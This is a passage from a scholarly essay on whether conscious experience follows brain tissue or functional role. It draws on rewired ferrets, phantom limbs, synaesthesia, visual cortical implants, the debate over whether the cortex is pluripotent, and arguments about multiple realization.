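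All earlier studies had scanned people's brains only after amputation, so researchers could only compare these people with others. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults twice before a planned amputation and again three and six months after it. They also scanned one participant after a year and a half and another after five years. The participants moved their fingers, lips and toes, and after surgery they tried to move their missing fingers. All three could feel these phantom fingers move, and trying to move them activated the cortex differently from imagining the movement.

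The maps hardly changed. The researchers used scans from before the amputation to train a computer program to recognise which finger a participant was moving. After the amputation, the program could identify which phantom finger was being moved with about 90 per cent accuracy in two participants and 67 per cent in the one scanned after five years, who already had trouble controlling the hand before surgery. Some analyses found that the fingers had become slightly less distinct in the maps. Lip activity did not spread into the hand area, and its level there was similar in 26 other people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier.

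The neuroscientist Ben Godde objected that these maps came from movement, whereas the monkey experiments had used touch. He also suggested that the participants' injuries might have changed their maps before the first scan. *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation* (Askham, 2025) reports both objections and a reply from Tamar Makin, who led the study. She said that moving the lips also stimulates their touch receptors, so a shift in the map for lip touch should have shown up. Her answer is reasonable for large shifts, but directly testing touch on the face would be better. It would also match the reports more closely, since people felt the missing hand when something touched their face, not when they moved their lips.

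Hurley and Noë's scheme applies only if signals from the face reach the arm area. If they don't, the feeling on the arm cannot be a case of that area dominating a new input, even if the feeling is genuine. The phantom arm is therefore no longer a secure example of dominance, at least in adults. Schone and colleagues note that other researchers have found changes of this kind in children.

Their results do support the related claim that an area can keep its usual experiential character without its usual input, since the hand area went on producing experiences of a hand for years after the hand was gone. But the area also kept much of its functional role, because the participants were still sending it commands to move particular fingers. Those who think character follows the tissue and those who think it follows the role would both have predicted this.

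### Colours that come with words

Some people see a colour whenever they hear or read a particular word, letter or number. In one test of this form of synaesthesia, experimenters showed people a field of 2s in which a few 5s, drawn as mirror images of the 2s, formed a shape. Most people could not see the shape, but it stood out at once to people for whom the two numbers had different colours. The colours therefore affect perception and are not just associations in memory.

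Julia Nunn, Jeffrey Gray and others found in 2002 that spoken words activated a colour area of the visual cortex in people with coloured hearing but not in others. Hurley and Noë interpret this as signals from hearing reaching the area through extra connections and producing its usual experience, colour, which would make it a case of dominance between two senses. They caution that no one has established whether unusual connections cause synaesthesia. The case also differs from the original scheme in that the colour area still receives its normal input from the eyes.

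Gray and his colleagues argued that coloured hearing refutes functionalism. They took functionalism to imply that a difference in experience always comes with a difference in function, and vice versa. Seeing a yellow wall and hearing "Wednesday" involve different functions, vision and language. If "Wednesday" looks yellow to someone, the same colour experience occurs with both. Gray added that the colour doesn't help the person understand the word and can even interfere. For example, people for whom the word "red" evokes green are slower to name colours.

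Fiona Macpherson replied that synaesthesia does not refute functionalism, because a functionalist need not accept that every difference in function makes a difference to experience. A burn and a cut can both cause pain. Light and a spoken word might likewise both cause a state that plays the role of an experience of yellow, for example by making a shape stand out from its background or slowing the naming of a different colour.

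Gray's case also does not refute C1, the claim that character follows role. A counterexample would need one role to produce two different characters, but in synaesthesia, as Gray describes it, two different roles produce the same character. His argument does show that a functionalist has to say which causes and effects belong to the role of a colour experience, as the mice that quickly learned to fear a light also showed.

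Synaesthetic colour and real colour do not have exactly the same effects. Jason Mattingley and others found that a letter's synaesthetic colour slowed synaesthetes down when they had to name a patch of a different colour. When the letter appeared too briefly for them to notice it, its colour no longer slowed them, although the letter still affected how quickly they named other letters. Synaesthetic colour seems to arise only once a person has consciously recognised the letter.

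### Light from electrodes in the visual cortex

In 1968, Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin showed that electrodes on the surface of the visual cortex could make a blind person see flashes of light. More recent implants use fine electrodes that penetrate the cortex and need less current. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* describes a woman who received 96 of these electrodes at age 57, after 16 years of complete blindness. Eighty-eight of them produced flashes, and electrodes as little as 0.4 millimetres apart could produce separate flashes. With training, she recognised letters such as I, L and C.

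According to *Advances in neuroprostheses*, blind people with another implant, the 60-electrode Orion, could locate fist-sized targets and detect a moving bar. *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* reports on two men with wireless implants of 400 and 512 electrodes. The man with 512 electrodes was 65 and had gradually lost his sight after a car accident at 17. The researchers were still mapping the flashes he saw.

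*The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 65-year-old man who regained some natural sight after receiving an electrode implant. He had lost all perception of light after damage to both optic nerves, but magnetic pulses still made him see flashes, which helped the surgeons decide where to place the implant. Two days after the operation, during tests of the electrodes, he said that he could see people moving near him, and he correctly described the position of a researcher's arms. His sight improved over the following months until he could read large letters with the implant switched off. It later declined, but 18 months after surgeons removed the electrodes, it was still better than before the operation. The case shows that his visual cortex could still support natural sight after nearly four years of blindness, but one case without a comparison cannot establish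 that the stimulation caused the recovery.

Stimulating these people's visual cortex still produced visual experiences years after it had lost its normal input, as William James would have expected in adults. But the electrodes supplied no signals from touch or hearing that could have given the experience a different character. The stimulated cells also presumably still sent signals to areas that had used them for seeing over several decades. The implant results, like the phantom fingers, therefore do not show whether the character of the experience depends on the tissue or on its role.

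An implant in someone who had never seen would be a much better test, because that person's visual cortex may have processed touch or language from the start. Elon Musk has said that Blindsight, an implant his company Neuralink is developing, could help people born blind. IBTimes UK's *'Superhuman Capabilities'* points out that no one has yet shown that it restores useful sight. Alfaro and colleagues note that no implant of this kind is available for clinical use.

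### Does the timing or the sense decide?

The timing of the change seems to explain only some of these cases. The ferrets and the early-blind Braille readers fit the idea that the cortex defers if the change comes early in life and dominates if it comes late. So do the implants, if seeing a flash of light counts as dominance. Synaesthesia does not fit, because it is an apparent case of dominance that people usually say they have had for as long as they can remember. The late-blind person who felt a pulse on the tongue does not fit either, because that looks like late deference.

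Hurley and Noë consider a weaker version, in which deference requires an early change but an early change does not guarantee it. That version allows for synaesthesia but not for the person who felt the pulse on the tongue. Leonardo Cohen's study of people who went blind after childhood doesn't help to decide, because Braille did not activate their visual cortex, so the study could not show what activity driven by touch would feel like there.

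People born without an arm could provide another test. Some of them have phantom arms, and if a touch on the face also produced a feeling on the phantom, that would be a case of dominance from birth. Hurley and Noë did not know whether this happens. The one-handed participants in Amoruso's experiment did report sensations on the missing hand, but they had no phantom sensations in ordinary life and were responding to a misleading instruction.

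Another simple explanation is that experience follows the input (deference) when the new input comes from a different sense, and follows the tissue (dominance) when it comes from the same sense. Synaesthesia counts against this too, since hearing and colour belong to different senses and the result is still dominance. So does the case of a late-blind person in whom sounds produced flashes of light. If Taylor was right about the goggles, they are a counterexample of the opposite kind, deference within one sense.

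Even if early changes always led to deference, that rule would not explain what an early change does to the brain, or to the way a person uses it, that a late change does not. Hurley and Noë therefore look for a cause that the timing of the change might affect.

### The sensorimotor explanation

Hurley and Noë argue that the character of an experience depends on a perceiver's practical grasp of sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which input changes with movement. They predict deference when the rerouting makes the cortical area part of a different pattern of contingencies and the perceiver can explore and learn that pattern. A rewired ferret that moves around in the light meets both conditions. Dominance occurs when the perceiver is passive or when the new signals "dangle", meaning they have little connection with the perceiver's movements or with the other senses.

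According to Hurley and Noë, this explains the phantom arm. An experimenter stroked the person's face, so the signals reaching the arm area did not depend on anything the person did. They predict that if the person stroked their own face while watching in a mirror, they would stop feeling the touch on the arm and feel it only on the face. They find some support in Ramachandran's mirror box, which makes the reflection of a person's intact hand appear where the missing one seems to be. One man's phantom hand had felt stuck in a painful position for ten years. When he tried to move both hands and saw the reflection move, he felt the phantom move too, and the pain eased.

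Synaesthesia is a harder case, and Hurley and Noë admit they have no worked-out account of it. They suggest that synaesthetic colours may dangle to some extent, since an unnoticed letter does not affect colour naming the way a noticed one does. But dangling comes in degrees, and unless researchers can measure it before they learn what a person experiences, they can too easily apply the word to every case of dominance afterwards.

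The tongue display raises a different problem for Hurley and Noë's account. If they are right, people who train with a camera-driven device should come to have vision-like experience. But a pulse over the visual cortex made trained users feel a tingle on the tongue, so the experience followed the skin the signals came from, not the visual pattern the device reproduced. Hurley and Noë could reply that the training consisted of telling shapes and directions apart, with little free exploration. That reply would be more convincing if people who had explored more freely felt something less like touch.

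O'Regan goes further, arguing that no part of the cortex generates an experience, because an experience is a way of interacting with the world. The softness of a sponge, for example, is the relation between pressing it and feeling it give way. On his view, the ferret's auditory cortex takes part in the animal's visual interactions with its surroundings, and seeing consists of those interactions rather than of sensations produced by the cortex.

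O'Regan supports this with the same argument from speed that he applies to substitution devices. When someone starts writing, they immediately feel the texture of the paper as if through the pen's point. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber one at the same time, and within minutes the touch seems to come from the rubber hand. O'Regan concludes that rewiring, which is presumably much slower, does not cause these changes in experience and only helps the person or animal interact more skilfully.

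The argument rules out slow growth of new connections as the cause of the fast changes, but the brain could still be responsible, because neurons can change how they respond in a fraction of a second without rewiring. The examples are also mostly changes in where a touch seems to be, so they give us little reason to think that a touch could come to be experienced as sight just as quickly. The ferrets had their whole development to adapt.

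### Functional role inside the brain

The philosopher Andy Clark is known for arguing that the mind can extend beyond the body, but he does not think that conscious experience does. Kiverstein and Farina describe two criticisms he made of Hurley and Noë in 2009. One is that Hurley and Noë confuse what an experience is about with the machinery that produces it. The way input changes with movement may help us decide which experiences count as the same, just as we sort maps by the cities they show. But that doesn't make the body and its surroundings part of the machinery, any more than a city is part of its map.

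Clark also holds that brain-based explanations can cover more than where in the brain activity occurs. They can describe what an area does together with other areas, and what its activity prepares a person to say and do. On the account he developed with colleagues, a visual experience consists in the person's direct knowledge of the actions now open to them. For instance, a cup looks to be on the left if the brain's current state puts the person in a position to reach left for it. This account still links experience to action, but through the brain's readiness to act rather than the movement itself.

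Jesse Prinz also explains experience by what happens inside the brain. On his theory, experience arises when attention makes information from an intermediate stage of sensory processing available to working memory. Sensory systems play a larger part in determining the character of experience on this theory than on Clark's, which fits Prinz's view that people who use tactile substitution devices still experience touch.

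Dreams favour explanations of this kind. They can be vividly visual even though the dreamer lies almost still with closed eyes and nothing in the bedroom changes in step with the dream. Noë doubts that a brain without a body could support the stable and detailed experience of the world that we have when awake. Many dreams lack that stability but are still visual.

Paralysis raises a similar and serious problem for anyone who identifies experience with ongoing interaction. Patients have sometimes woken during surgery while a drug prevented all voluntary movement, and some have later described hearing the staff and feeling pain. Hurley and Noë can say that the patient still has the practical knowledge built up by earlier movement, even if they can't use it for now. But that knowledge presumably depends on lasting features of the brain. If it can sustain experience while the body is still, their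 account becomes closer to Clark's, and they disagree with him mainly about how the brain acquired those features.

An explanation by role inside the brain also accounts well for the cases of dominance. The colour area in synaesthesia still has its usual effects on attention and judgement, and the late-blind person's visual cortex still sends signals to areas that process them as visual. This explanation can also account for an experiment by Malika Auvray and others, in which sighted people used The vOICe, a device that turns images into sound. One participant's experience felt visual when he was locating an object and auditory when he was recognising its shape. The device worked the same way throughout, but he was using the sounds for different purposes.

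This explanation is weak because it can accommodate almost any result. A researcher could conclude that the visual cortex has taken on the role of touch if a blind person feels a tingle, or that it has kept the role of vision if the person sees a flash. To make a prediction, the researcher would have to measure the role independently, for example by tracing where activity spreads after a pulse, before asking what the person experienced.

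### A change in local circuitry

The remaining explanation is that the character of an experience depends on the kind of neural process in an area, and that new input can change that process. The best example is the ferrets' rewired auditory cortex, which took on some of the internal wiring of visual cortex. The identity theory then predicts deference, as long as we don't assume that each area can host only one kind of process.

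In their notes for a talk on the same work, Hurley and Noë accept that rerouting can change the neural properties of an area, even at the level of single cells. Deference is therefore compatible with the claim that experience depends wholly on neural properties, so that two people with the same neural properties would have the same experience. They object that this claim does not explain why a given neural process goes with seeing rather than hearing. They also note the obvious reply that a complete table matching neural processes to experiences might be all there is to find.

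Local circuitry would explain why timing matters, since changes during a critical period should lead to deference more often. The visual cortex of someone who goes blind as an adult would keep most of its circuits, which could be why stimulating it with electrodes still makes the person see light.

The substrate view has more trouble explaining rapid changes. After fairly brief training, a late-blind person came to feel a pulse to the visual cortex as a sensation on the tongue, and the training is unlikely to have rebuilt much of that cortex. No one has shown that the visual cortex of early-blind people has developed the circuits typical of touch areas, either. A defender of the view could say that small changes in the strength of existing connections were enough, or that the effect of the pulse spread to the somatosensory cortex and produced the feeling there.

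### Where the predictions differ

The existing cases do not show which of these explanations is right, partly because most of them changed the input, the role and the circuits together. The experiments in the table would distinguish between the explanations. In one, an implant in the visual cortex of a late-blind person would receive signals from pressure sensors in a glove instead of from a camera. The wearer would control the stimulation by handling objects, as in ordinary touch, but the electrodes would be in tissue that was once used for sight.

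| Test | If sensorimotor contingencies decide | If role inside the brain decides | If local circuitry decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a genuine feeling on a missing arm strokes their own face in front of a mirror | The feeling on the arm fades | It fades if other areas stop treating the signals as coming from the arm | It stays, at least at first |
| A late-blind person uses an implant that a glove controls | The flashes give way to something like touch | They give way if the brain comes to use the signals as it uses touch | The person still sees flashes unless the circuits change |
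| A person blind from birth uses a camera-driven implant | The experience becomes vision-like with active use | It first resembles whatever the area was used for, and may change with use | It is visual only if visual circuits are present or can still develop |

The mirror experiment is the simplest to run, but researchers would first have to find people who feel such touches without prompting. The glove experiment would require an implant and a volunteer willing to spend time learning something other than sight. Participants would also have to describe what they felt before the experimenters told them what to expect, since Amoruso's participants reported sensations on missing hands after little more than a suggestion.

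## Whether the cortex takes on new functions or uses old ones

To explain deference by a change in a cortical area's role or local circuitry, we have to assume that new input can make the area do something it could not do before. Neuroscientists disagree about whether this happens. Some think a newborn's cortex could take on almost any function. Others think an area only makes more use of abilities it already has. If the second group is right, the rewired ferrets and the blind Braille readers reveal less than they seem to about whether experience depends on function or on tissue.

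### The case for a pluripotent cortex

Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017) that human cortical areas are "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that each could come to serve any of a broad range of unrelated functions. The term comes from biology, where a pluripotent cell can develop into many kinds of tissue.

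The visual cortex's responses to grammar and arithmetic in blind people are better evidence of new functions than its responses to Braille, which are easier to explain by an old one. Touch and sight both convey shape, so a visual area that responds to raised dots may be doing much the same thing it would have done with print. Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, draw on three earlier experiments in which 23 blind and 18 sighted people listened to sentences, equations and simple sounds. In the blind group, one part of the visual cortex responded more to sentences than to made-up words. Another responded more when people compared two equations than when they compared two sentences. A third responded more when a sound told them to hold back a response than when it told them to make one. Each difference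 was larger than in the sighted group. Every comparison was between two listening tasks, so hearing alone cannot explain the differences, and general alertness cannot easily explain why different parts of the visual cortex responded more to different tasks.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, review further evidence of this kind. In people born blind, the visual cortex responds more strongly to sentences with more complex grammar, and those with more of this activity do better at grammatical tasks. Its activity also varies with the difficulty of mathematical problems, and partly separate regions of it are active when they retrieve long-term memories.

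If the cortex is most flexible early in life, these responses should be strongest in people born blind. The responses to spoken language and mathematics are stronger or more differentiated in people born blind than in those who lost their sight as adults. Other responses depend less on the age at which blindness begins. For example, part of the visual cortex can come to respond to the identity of a voice even in people who lost their sight later in life.

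### What would count as reorganisation

Tamar Makin, who led the scans of people before and after amputation, and John Krakauer argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* that the cortex is not pluripotent at any age. They accept that people adapt to injury and that experience strengthens and weakens existing connections, but they use "reorganisation" only when an area acquires a new computation. A computation here is what an area does with its input, such as picking out edges at a particular angle.

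They set three criteria. The area must respond to a new input, it must perform a computation it does not perform in a typical brain, and both changes must matter to behaviour. In places they tighten the behavioural criterion to require a change in the area's "connectional fingerprint", the combination of long-range connections and internal properties that gives an area its function. Under the stricter wording, a rewired auditory cortex might guide behaviour as well as a normal visual cortex does and still fail, because it kept the auditory system's usual long-range connections.

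An experiment on mice illustrates what Makin and Krakauer think usually happens instead. Each whisker has its own small patch of touch cortex, which also contains some cells that respond to neighbouring whiskers. Zeiger and colleagues destroyed one whisker's patch by inducing a stroke. If the surrounding cortex had reorganised, more cells there should have responded to that whisker, but their number did not increase. Cells that already responded to it began to respond more strongly, but only after the experimenters plucked the other whiskers, which forced the mouse to rely on that one.

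Makin and Krakauer also attribute apparent takeovers of cortex to the way researchers draw brain maps. A typical map labels each spot with the finger that excites it most and ignores weaker responses to the others. When researchers numbed one finger, its neighbours seemed to take over its area. But the researchers could produce the same map from scans made before the anaesthetic by leaving that finger out of the comparison, which showed that the area already responded to the neighbouring fingers.

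| Criterion | Rewired ferrets | People born blind |
|---|---|---|
| New input | Present, but only because of surgery | Not shown, because weak input from touch and hearing may already exist in sighted people |
| New computation | A map of preferred angles appears in auditory cortex | Not shown, because higher visual areas keep their specialities and the evidence on language has other explanations |
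| Relevance to behaviour | The ferrets needed the area to detect light, but the task did not test the map | Not shown conclusively, because magnetic pulses affect other areas too |

### Detecting a light

The ferrets come closest to meeting the criteria. Makin and Krakauer accept that the ferrets' auditory cortex received new input and formed a new map, but they object that the ferrets could have chosen the correct spout using only signal detection, which auditory cortex already performs.

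Sur's group had similarly suggested that primary sensory areas may "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". Makin and Krakauer attribute this to the areas' shared architecture, in which local circuits amplify signals from the thalamus and inhibition between neighbouring cells helps shape the response. They ask whether the ferrets would have done as well if the fibres had grown into the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which lacks the features of a primary sensory area. Success there would be much better evidence of pluripotency.

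However, the ferrets did more than detect signals, since they also told apart stripes with different spacings. Auditory cortex might already be able to do this too, if it compares activity at neighbouring places on its map of sound frequency. A better test would be to have the ferrets distinguish vertical from horizontal stripes with the same spacing, first without the visual thalamus and then without the rewired cortex. Until someone does this, it remains open whether the ferrets used the new map.

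### The evidence from blindness

Makin and Krakauer are more sceptical that the visual cortex takes on new functions in blind people. Greater activity there during touch or hearing need not mean that new signals have reached it. Weak signals from the other senses may reach the visual cortex in everyone, and blindness may only reduce the inhibition that normally suppresses them. They also argue that most of the reliable effects occur in higher visual areas, some of which respond to touch and sound in sighted people too.

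Leonardo Cohen's experiment on Braille reading seems to meet the behavioural criterion, because magnetic pulses over the visual cortex caused twice as many errors as pulses into the air. Makin and Krakauer are suspicious because these pulses did more harm than pulses over the touch area. If the visual cortex had taken over the touch area's role, they argue, it should not matter more than the touch area itself. Their argument counts against the idea that the visual cortex duplicates the touch area, but the visual cortex could still perform a later step, such as working out the shape of a letter.

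They add that pulses over blind people's visual cortex also impair their handling of word meanings, so the Braille errors may not be errors of touch. This supports Bedny's view at least as much as theirs, because a visual area that contributes to meaning has changed more than a visual area that contributes to touch. Their stronger objection, which applies to both results, is that repeated pulses affect areas beyond the one under the coil.

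Blind people may do better on touch tasks simply because they use touch more, so their better performance is not good evidence of extra computing power either. In one study, blind people initially had finer touch than sighted people, but after up to four days of practice the groups no longer differed reliably.

The most direct evidence that the visual cortex keeps its old abilities comes from children, some as old as 12, who gained sight after surgeons removed their congenital cataracts. They could see something immediately, and they were susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make equal bars look unequal. Makin and Krakauer argue that restoring sight should achieve little if the visual cortex had taken on another function. They acknowledge that some light may have reached the children's eyes before surgery, but cite work on fish in which working visual circuits developed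 without any neural activity.

However, a cortical area can have more than one ability, so early sight of this kind does not rule out that the visual cortex had also begun to help with language. Tian and colleagues cite studies in which people who grew up blind and later gained sight had trouble combining information from different senses. Their visual cortex had kept some of its original abilities but did not work quite like that of someone who had always seen.

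### The same task with a different sense

An intermediate view is that an area keeps its task but can perform it with information from another sense. Neuroscientists call such an area supramodal or metamodal. For example, an area that recognises shapes would do so whether the information came from the eyes or the fingertips. Such an area would meet the criterion of a new input more clearly than the criterion of a new computation.

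A brain-scanning study by Mattioni and colleagues supports the view that the visual cortex of blind people uses old functions rather than taking on new ones. Sighted people saw objects from several natural categories and also heard sounds associated with them, while early-blind people heard only the sounds. The researchers measured how well activity in a region on the underside of the visual cortex distinguished each category from every other, then compared the overall pattern of similarities between categories. The pattern that sounds produced in blind people resembled the one that sight produced in sighted people. Sounds also produced activity in sighted people's visual cortex that carried some information about the categories, as Makin and Krakauer would expect if blindness had strengthened an existing ability.

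Scans cannot show that an area contributes to behaviour, but temporarily disabling the area can. Meredith and colleagues did this in cats by cooling an auditory area that hearing cats use to locate sounds. In three cats deafened soon after birth, cooling almost abolished the ability to locate things by sight on the side opposite the cooled area, but it had no such effect in hearing cats. The area was therefore still used to locate things, but by sight instead of sound. Cooling the primary auditory cortex did not affect the deaf cats' vision, which suggests that losing hearing does not give that area the visual role it acquired in the rewired ferrets.

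The responses to equations and sentences are much harder to explain on this view. If an area keeps its old task, that task must be one that vision shares with arithmetic or with grammar. Anatomy may explain part of the result, since the regions that Tian and colleagues studied extend beyond the visual cortex into the intraparietal sulcus, which is also active during arithmetic in sighted people. But that does not explain why other parts of the visual cortex respond more to sentences than to made-up words, or why the response grows as the grammar gets more complex.

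### Sighted learners and newborns

Magnetic pulses over the visual cortex also disrupted Braille reading in the sighted women whom Bola and colleagues trained, although these women still used that cortex to see. Makin and Krakauer use earlier work on sighted learners to argue that training brings out an ability the cortex already had. This is plausible for the visual word form area, which already recognises written words. The effect of pulses over early visual cortex is harder for them to explain, because they think low-level sensory areas are the least able to work with another sense. But because Braille is a form of reading, learning it tells us little about whether the visual cortex could come to process grammar.

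Infants show what the visual cortex is like before years of sight or blindness have shaped it. Tian and colleagues compared scans of 475 infants, most of them a few weeks old, with scans of 30 adults born blind and 50 blindfolded sighted adults. They measured functional connectivity, or how closely activity in two areas rises and falls together, while the participants had no task.

In sighted adults, the visual cortex was more closely connected in this sense with the areas for hearing, touch and movement than with the prefrontal cortex, which contributes to language, mathematics and self-control. In adults born blind, its connection with the prefrontal cortex was stronger. The infants' secondary visual areas, which lie outside the primary visual cortex, were more like those of the blind adults.

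| Comparison | Correlation with blind adults' pattern | Correlation with sighted adults' pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Infants' secondary visual areas | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Infants' primary visual cortex | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The difference is statistically reliable for the secondary areas but not for primary visual cortex. The infants had 0 to 20 weeks of visual experience, and those with more did not resemble the sighted adults more closely, so vision presumably takes more than 20 weeks to have this effect.

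Blindness also had its own effect on connectivity. In blind adults, visual areas were connected much more strongly to the prefrontal cortex in the same hemisphere than to that in the opposite hemisphere. This difference was smaller in infants and sighted adults. In blind adults, the visual areas that respond to language were also connected most strongly to the prefrontal areas that respond to language. The infants lacked this pattern, although the connections of the visual areas that later respond to mathematics in blind people were already the most strongly biased toward the corresponding prefrontal area.

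These results partly support both sides. If the visual and prefrontal cortex already work together in newborns, blind people's visual cortex may not need a new input to take part in language, which supports Makin and Krakauer. But they judge whether something is new by comparing it with a typical brain, usually an adult's, and the infant data suggest that the typical adult pattern partly results from seeing. An existing connection also doesn't imply an existing computation, because the infants' visual cortex might have received signals from language areas without being able to do anything useful with them.

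The study's limits make it unsafe to draw much stronger conclusions. Two areas can be active together because a third drives both. The language areas may also lie in a slightly different place in infants, which could hide some of their specialisation. Nobody yet knows whether an infant's visual cortex responds to sentences as a blind adult's does.

### How far apart the two sides remain

Xiao and colleagues, replying to Makin and Krakauer, accept the three criteria as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense. But they argue that stronger existing inputs or an ability to work with any sense cannot explain why the visual cortex prefers particular cognitive tasks and responds to their difficulty. Still, they use "functional reorganization" only to describe when visual areas become active and how they interact with other areas, and they do not claim that anyone has conclusively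 shown a new computation. Xiao and Tian also worked on the infant study with Bedny, so this concession comes from researchers close to the pluripotency side.

Others make a stronger claim, which Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024) restated in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent* a few months after Makin and Krakauer's paper appeared. In *Neuroplasticity*, Bedny (2024) describes their position as the view that the visual cortex has entirely changed function, from low-level vision to language. She contrasts it with the view that the cortex still performs its original computations, but on input from a different sense, and says the matter is still in dispute.

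In the newer version of the pluripotency account, the connections a baby is born with limit what an area can become. Makin and Krakauer also emphasise those connections, so the disagreement is now mainly about how many different functions the same connections can support. Some features of the visual cortex seem fixed. Xiao and colleagues report that activity in primary visual cortex and its neighbours remains coordinated in a map-like way even in people born without eyes. But an area could keep that layout and use it for something other than sight, as may happen when blind people listen to complicated sentences.

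### What follows for the argument

The dispute affects both P1, the premise that an unusual cortical area does the processing, and P2, the premise that the functional role is the usual one.

| Account | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| The cortex is pluripotent | An area with no earlier connection to the work can do it | The area can acquire the role it needs |
| An area keeps its task but changes its input | The area is unusual for that sense, but not for that task | The task is the same, but some of its causes and effects may differ |
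| An area strengthens an old ability | The area is in a different place but could always do the work | The role is the usual one only where the two areas' abilities overlap |

If Makin and Krakauer are right about the ferrets, P1 is still true, because the animals needed their auditory cortex to respond to light. But P1 would then be much weaker evidence that function is independent of tissue, because the ferrets would show only that similar tissue can do similar work. Similarly, running the same program on two laptops of the same model would tell us little about whether it could run on a different kind of machine.

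A functionalist can reply that the shared computation explains the result, whichever area performs it. But the two areas also share their basic circuitry, so an identity theorist can attribute the result to the shared neural process instead. The ferret experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it does not separate the computation from the kind of circuit that performs it.

The reply also creates a problem for functionalists. If normal auditory and visual cortex perform the same basic operations, those operations cannot explain why activity in one usually goes with hearing and activity in the other with seeing. The explanation must include more of the functional role, such as where the signals come from and what the rest of the brain does with them. P2 must then hold at that finer grain. The rewired auditory cortex gets its signals from the eye, as visual cortex does, but passes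 at least some of them to other auditory areas. Its acuity is also lower, which *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* accepts as a reason to deny that the ferrets are a case of multiple realization.

Pluripotency would better support P1 and P2, but the strongest evidence for it, the language results, does little to support P3, the premise about experiential character. Understanding grammar has no obvious sensory character that could move from one cortical area to another. The language results are more useful against William James's view, since complicated grammar activates blind listeners' visual cortex and presumably gives them no visual experience. His defenders can give the same replies as they can for the pulses felt on the tongue.

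## Whether the cases show one mental state in different physical forms

If a rewired ferret sees with its auditory cortex, one kind of mental state may occur in two kinds of brain tissue. That would be multiple realization if the tissues differed in a relevant way, and many philosophers think multiple realization refutes the mind–brain identity theory. The ferrets and blind Braille readers are attractive evidence because they are real, whereas much of the debate has relied on imagined robots and Martians.

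### Why plasticity entered the debate

In 1972, Ned Block and Jerry Fodor argued against the identity theory by appealing to both plasticity and equipotentiality, the idea that neural tissue has no built-in specialisation. The psychologist Karl Lashley had proposed equipotentiality because the effects of a brain injury did not depend reliably on its location. If any patch of cortex could do any job, no job could be identical to the activity of one kind of patch. Neuroscientists have since abandoned equipotentiality, so the argument now depends on plasticity.

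Identity theorists can answer examples from other species by saying that pain could be one brain state in humans and another in molluscs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, David Lewis compared the claim that pain is a single brain state to the claim that there is only one winning lottery number, which is true of each week even though the winning number changes.

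Ronald Endicott argued in 1993 that plasticity undermines this reply, because different neural structures can serve the same function within one species, or even in one person before and after an injury. An identity theorist could restrict the claim further, to one person at one time, but Block had already objected in 1978 that psychology would then lose most of its generalisations. Terence Horgan went further than Endicott, writing that "multiple realizability might well begin at home", perhaps even in one person at a single moment, though he stressed that nobody knew whether it did.

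Jaegwon Kim and John Bickle answered that neuroscience would not work as well as it does if brains varied so radically. Researchers learn about human vision by studying macaques, for example. Plasticity also follows a regular course, through mechanisms that many species share. People who recover a function after brain damage usually perform it worse than before, so it is unclear whether they have recovered the same function.

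### Same function, different mechanism

*Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?* (Maimon and Hemmo, 2022) quotes a test for multiple realization from Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro's *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). The mental kind must be the same, and the physical kinds must differ in a way that affects how the system performs the function and goes beyond ordinary variation between individuals.

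Shapiro illustrates the last condition with corkscrews. Two that differ only in colour, or only in being made of steel or aluminium, are not different realizations of a corkscrew, because both pull corks in the same way. A pump that forced the cork out with compressed air would be a better candidate. Even a large anatomical difference does not automatically meet this condition. *Bird Brains* (2017), a post about the book, discusses birds, which have no neocortex and process sound in a different structure, and cautions that not every variation in nature is multiple realization.

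The table compares sight through the ferrets' rewired auditory cortex with sight through normal visual cortex.

| | What is the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| What the animal can do | It treats lights as lights and can tell stripes of different widths apart | Its acuity is lower |
| How the cortex responds | Cells prefer particular angles just as strongly, and patches with similar preferences are connected | The map is less regular, and each cell covers a larger part of the visual field |
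| Where the signals come from | The retina, through the thalamus | The auditory thalamus relays them, and they come mostly from a different class of retinal cell |

The ferrets would pass the test only if there were a complete match in the first row and a relevant difference in the second. The location of the auditory cortex is not a relevant difference in itself. If the same circuit did the same work elsewhere in the brain, the change of location would be irrelevant, as a change of colour is in a corkscrew.

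### Shapiro's dilemma

In 2000, Shapiro argued that apparent cases of multiple realization face a dilemma. If two systems share the properties that matter to a function, they are a single realization of it. If they differ in those properties, they are probably not doing the same thing, and the only generalizations that cover both are then "numbingly dull", such as that camera eyes and compound eyes both let an animal see.

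According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Shapiro applied both objections to the ferrets, arguing that the rewired cortex is not a second realization to the extent that it has come to resemble visual cortex, and that its remaining differences make the animal see worse. Critics can use either objection because, as Mark Couch argued in 2004, a defender of multiple realization has to show both that the physical states differ in type and that the functions are identical in type. Couch's example is the octopus eye, which resembles a primate's but has different pigments and focuses light differently, so it responds to different stimuli and at different speeds.

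The ferrets' lower acuity may come from the retinal cells that supply the signals, not from what the cortex does with them, which weakens the objection from poorer sight. A short-sighted person sees less sharply without glasses, but nobody concludes that their visual cortex has changed its function. Poor acuity supports Shapiro's argument only if the auditory cortex causes it, and the experiments did not establish whether the cortex or the retinal cells were responsible.

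Another reply is that different realizers need not have different functions. *Functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020) argues that physical states of different kinds can still form a single kind in psychology or neuroscience. For the ferrets, this would require informative generalisations that hold for both cortical areas. One candidate is the tilt aftereffect, in which upright stripes look tilted one way after people stare at stripes tilted the other way. If the same effect occurred through the rewired cortex, the two areas would share an informative generalisation. Shapiro could still ask whether similar circuits explained the effect in both areas. If they did, the rewired cortex would again be a second example of the same realization.

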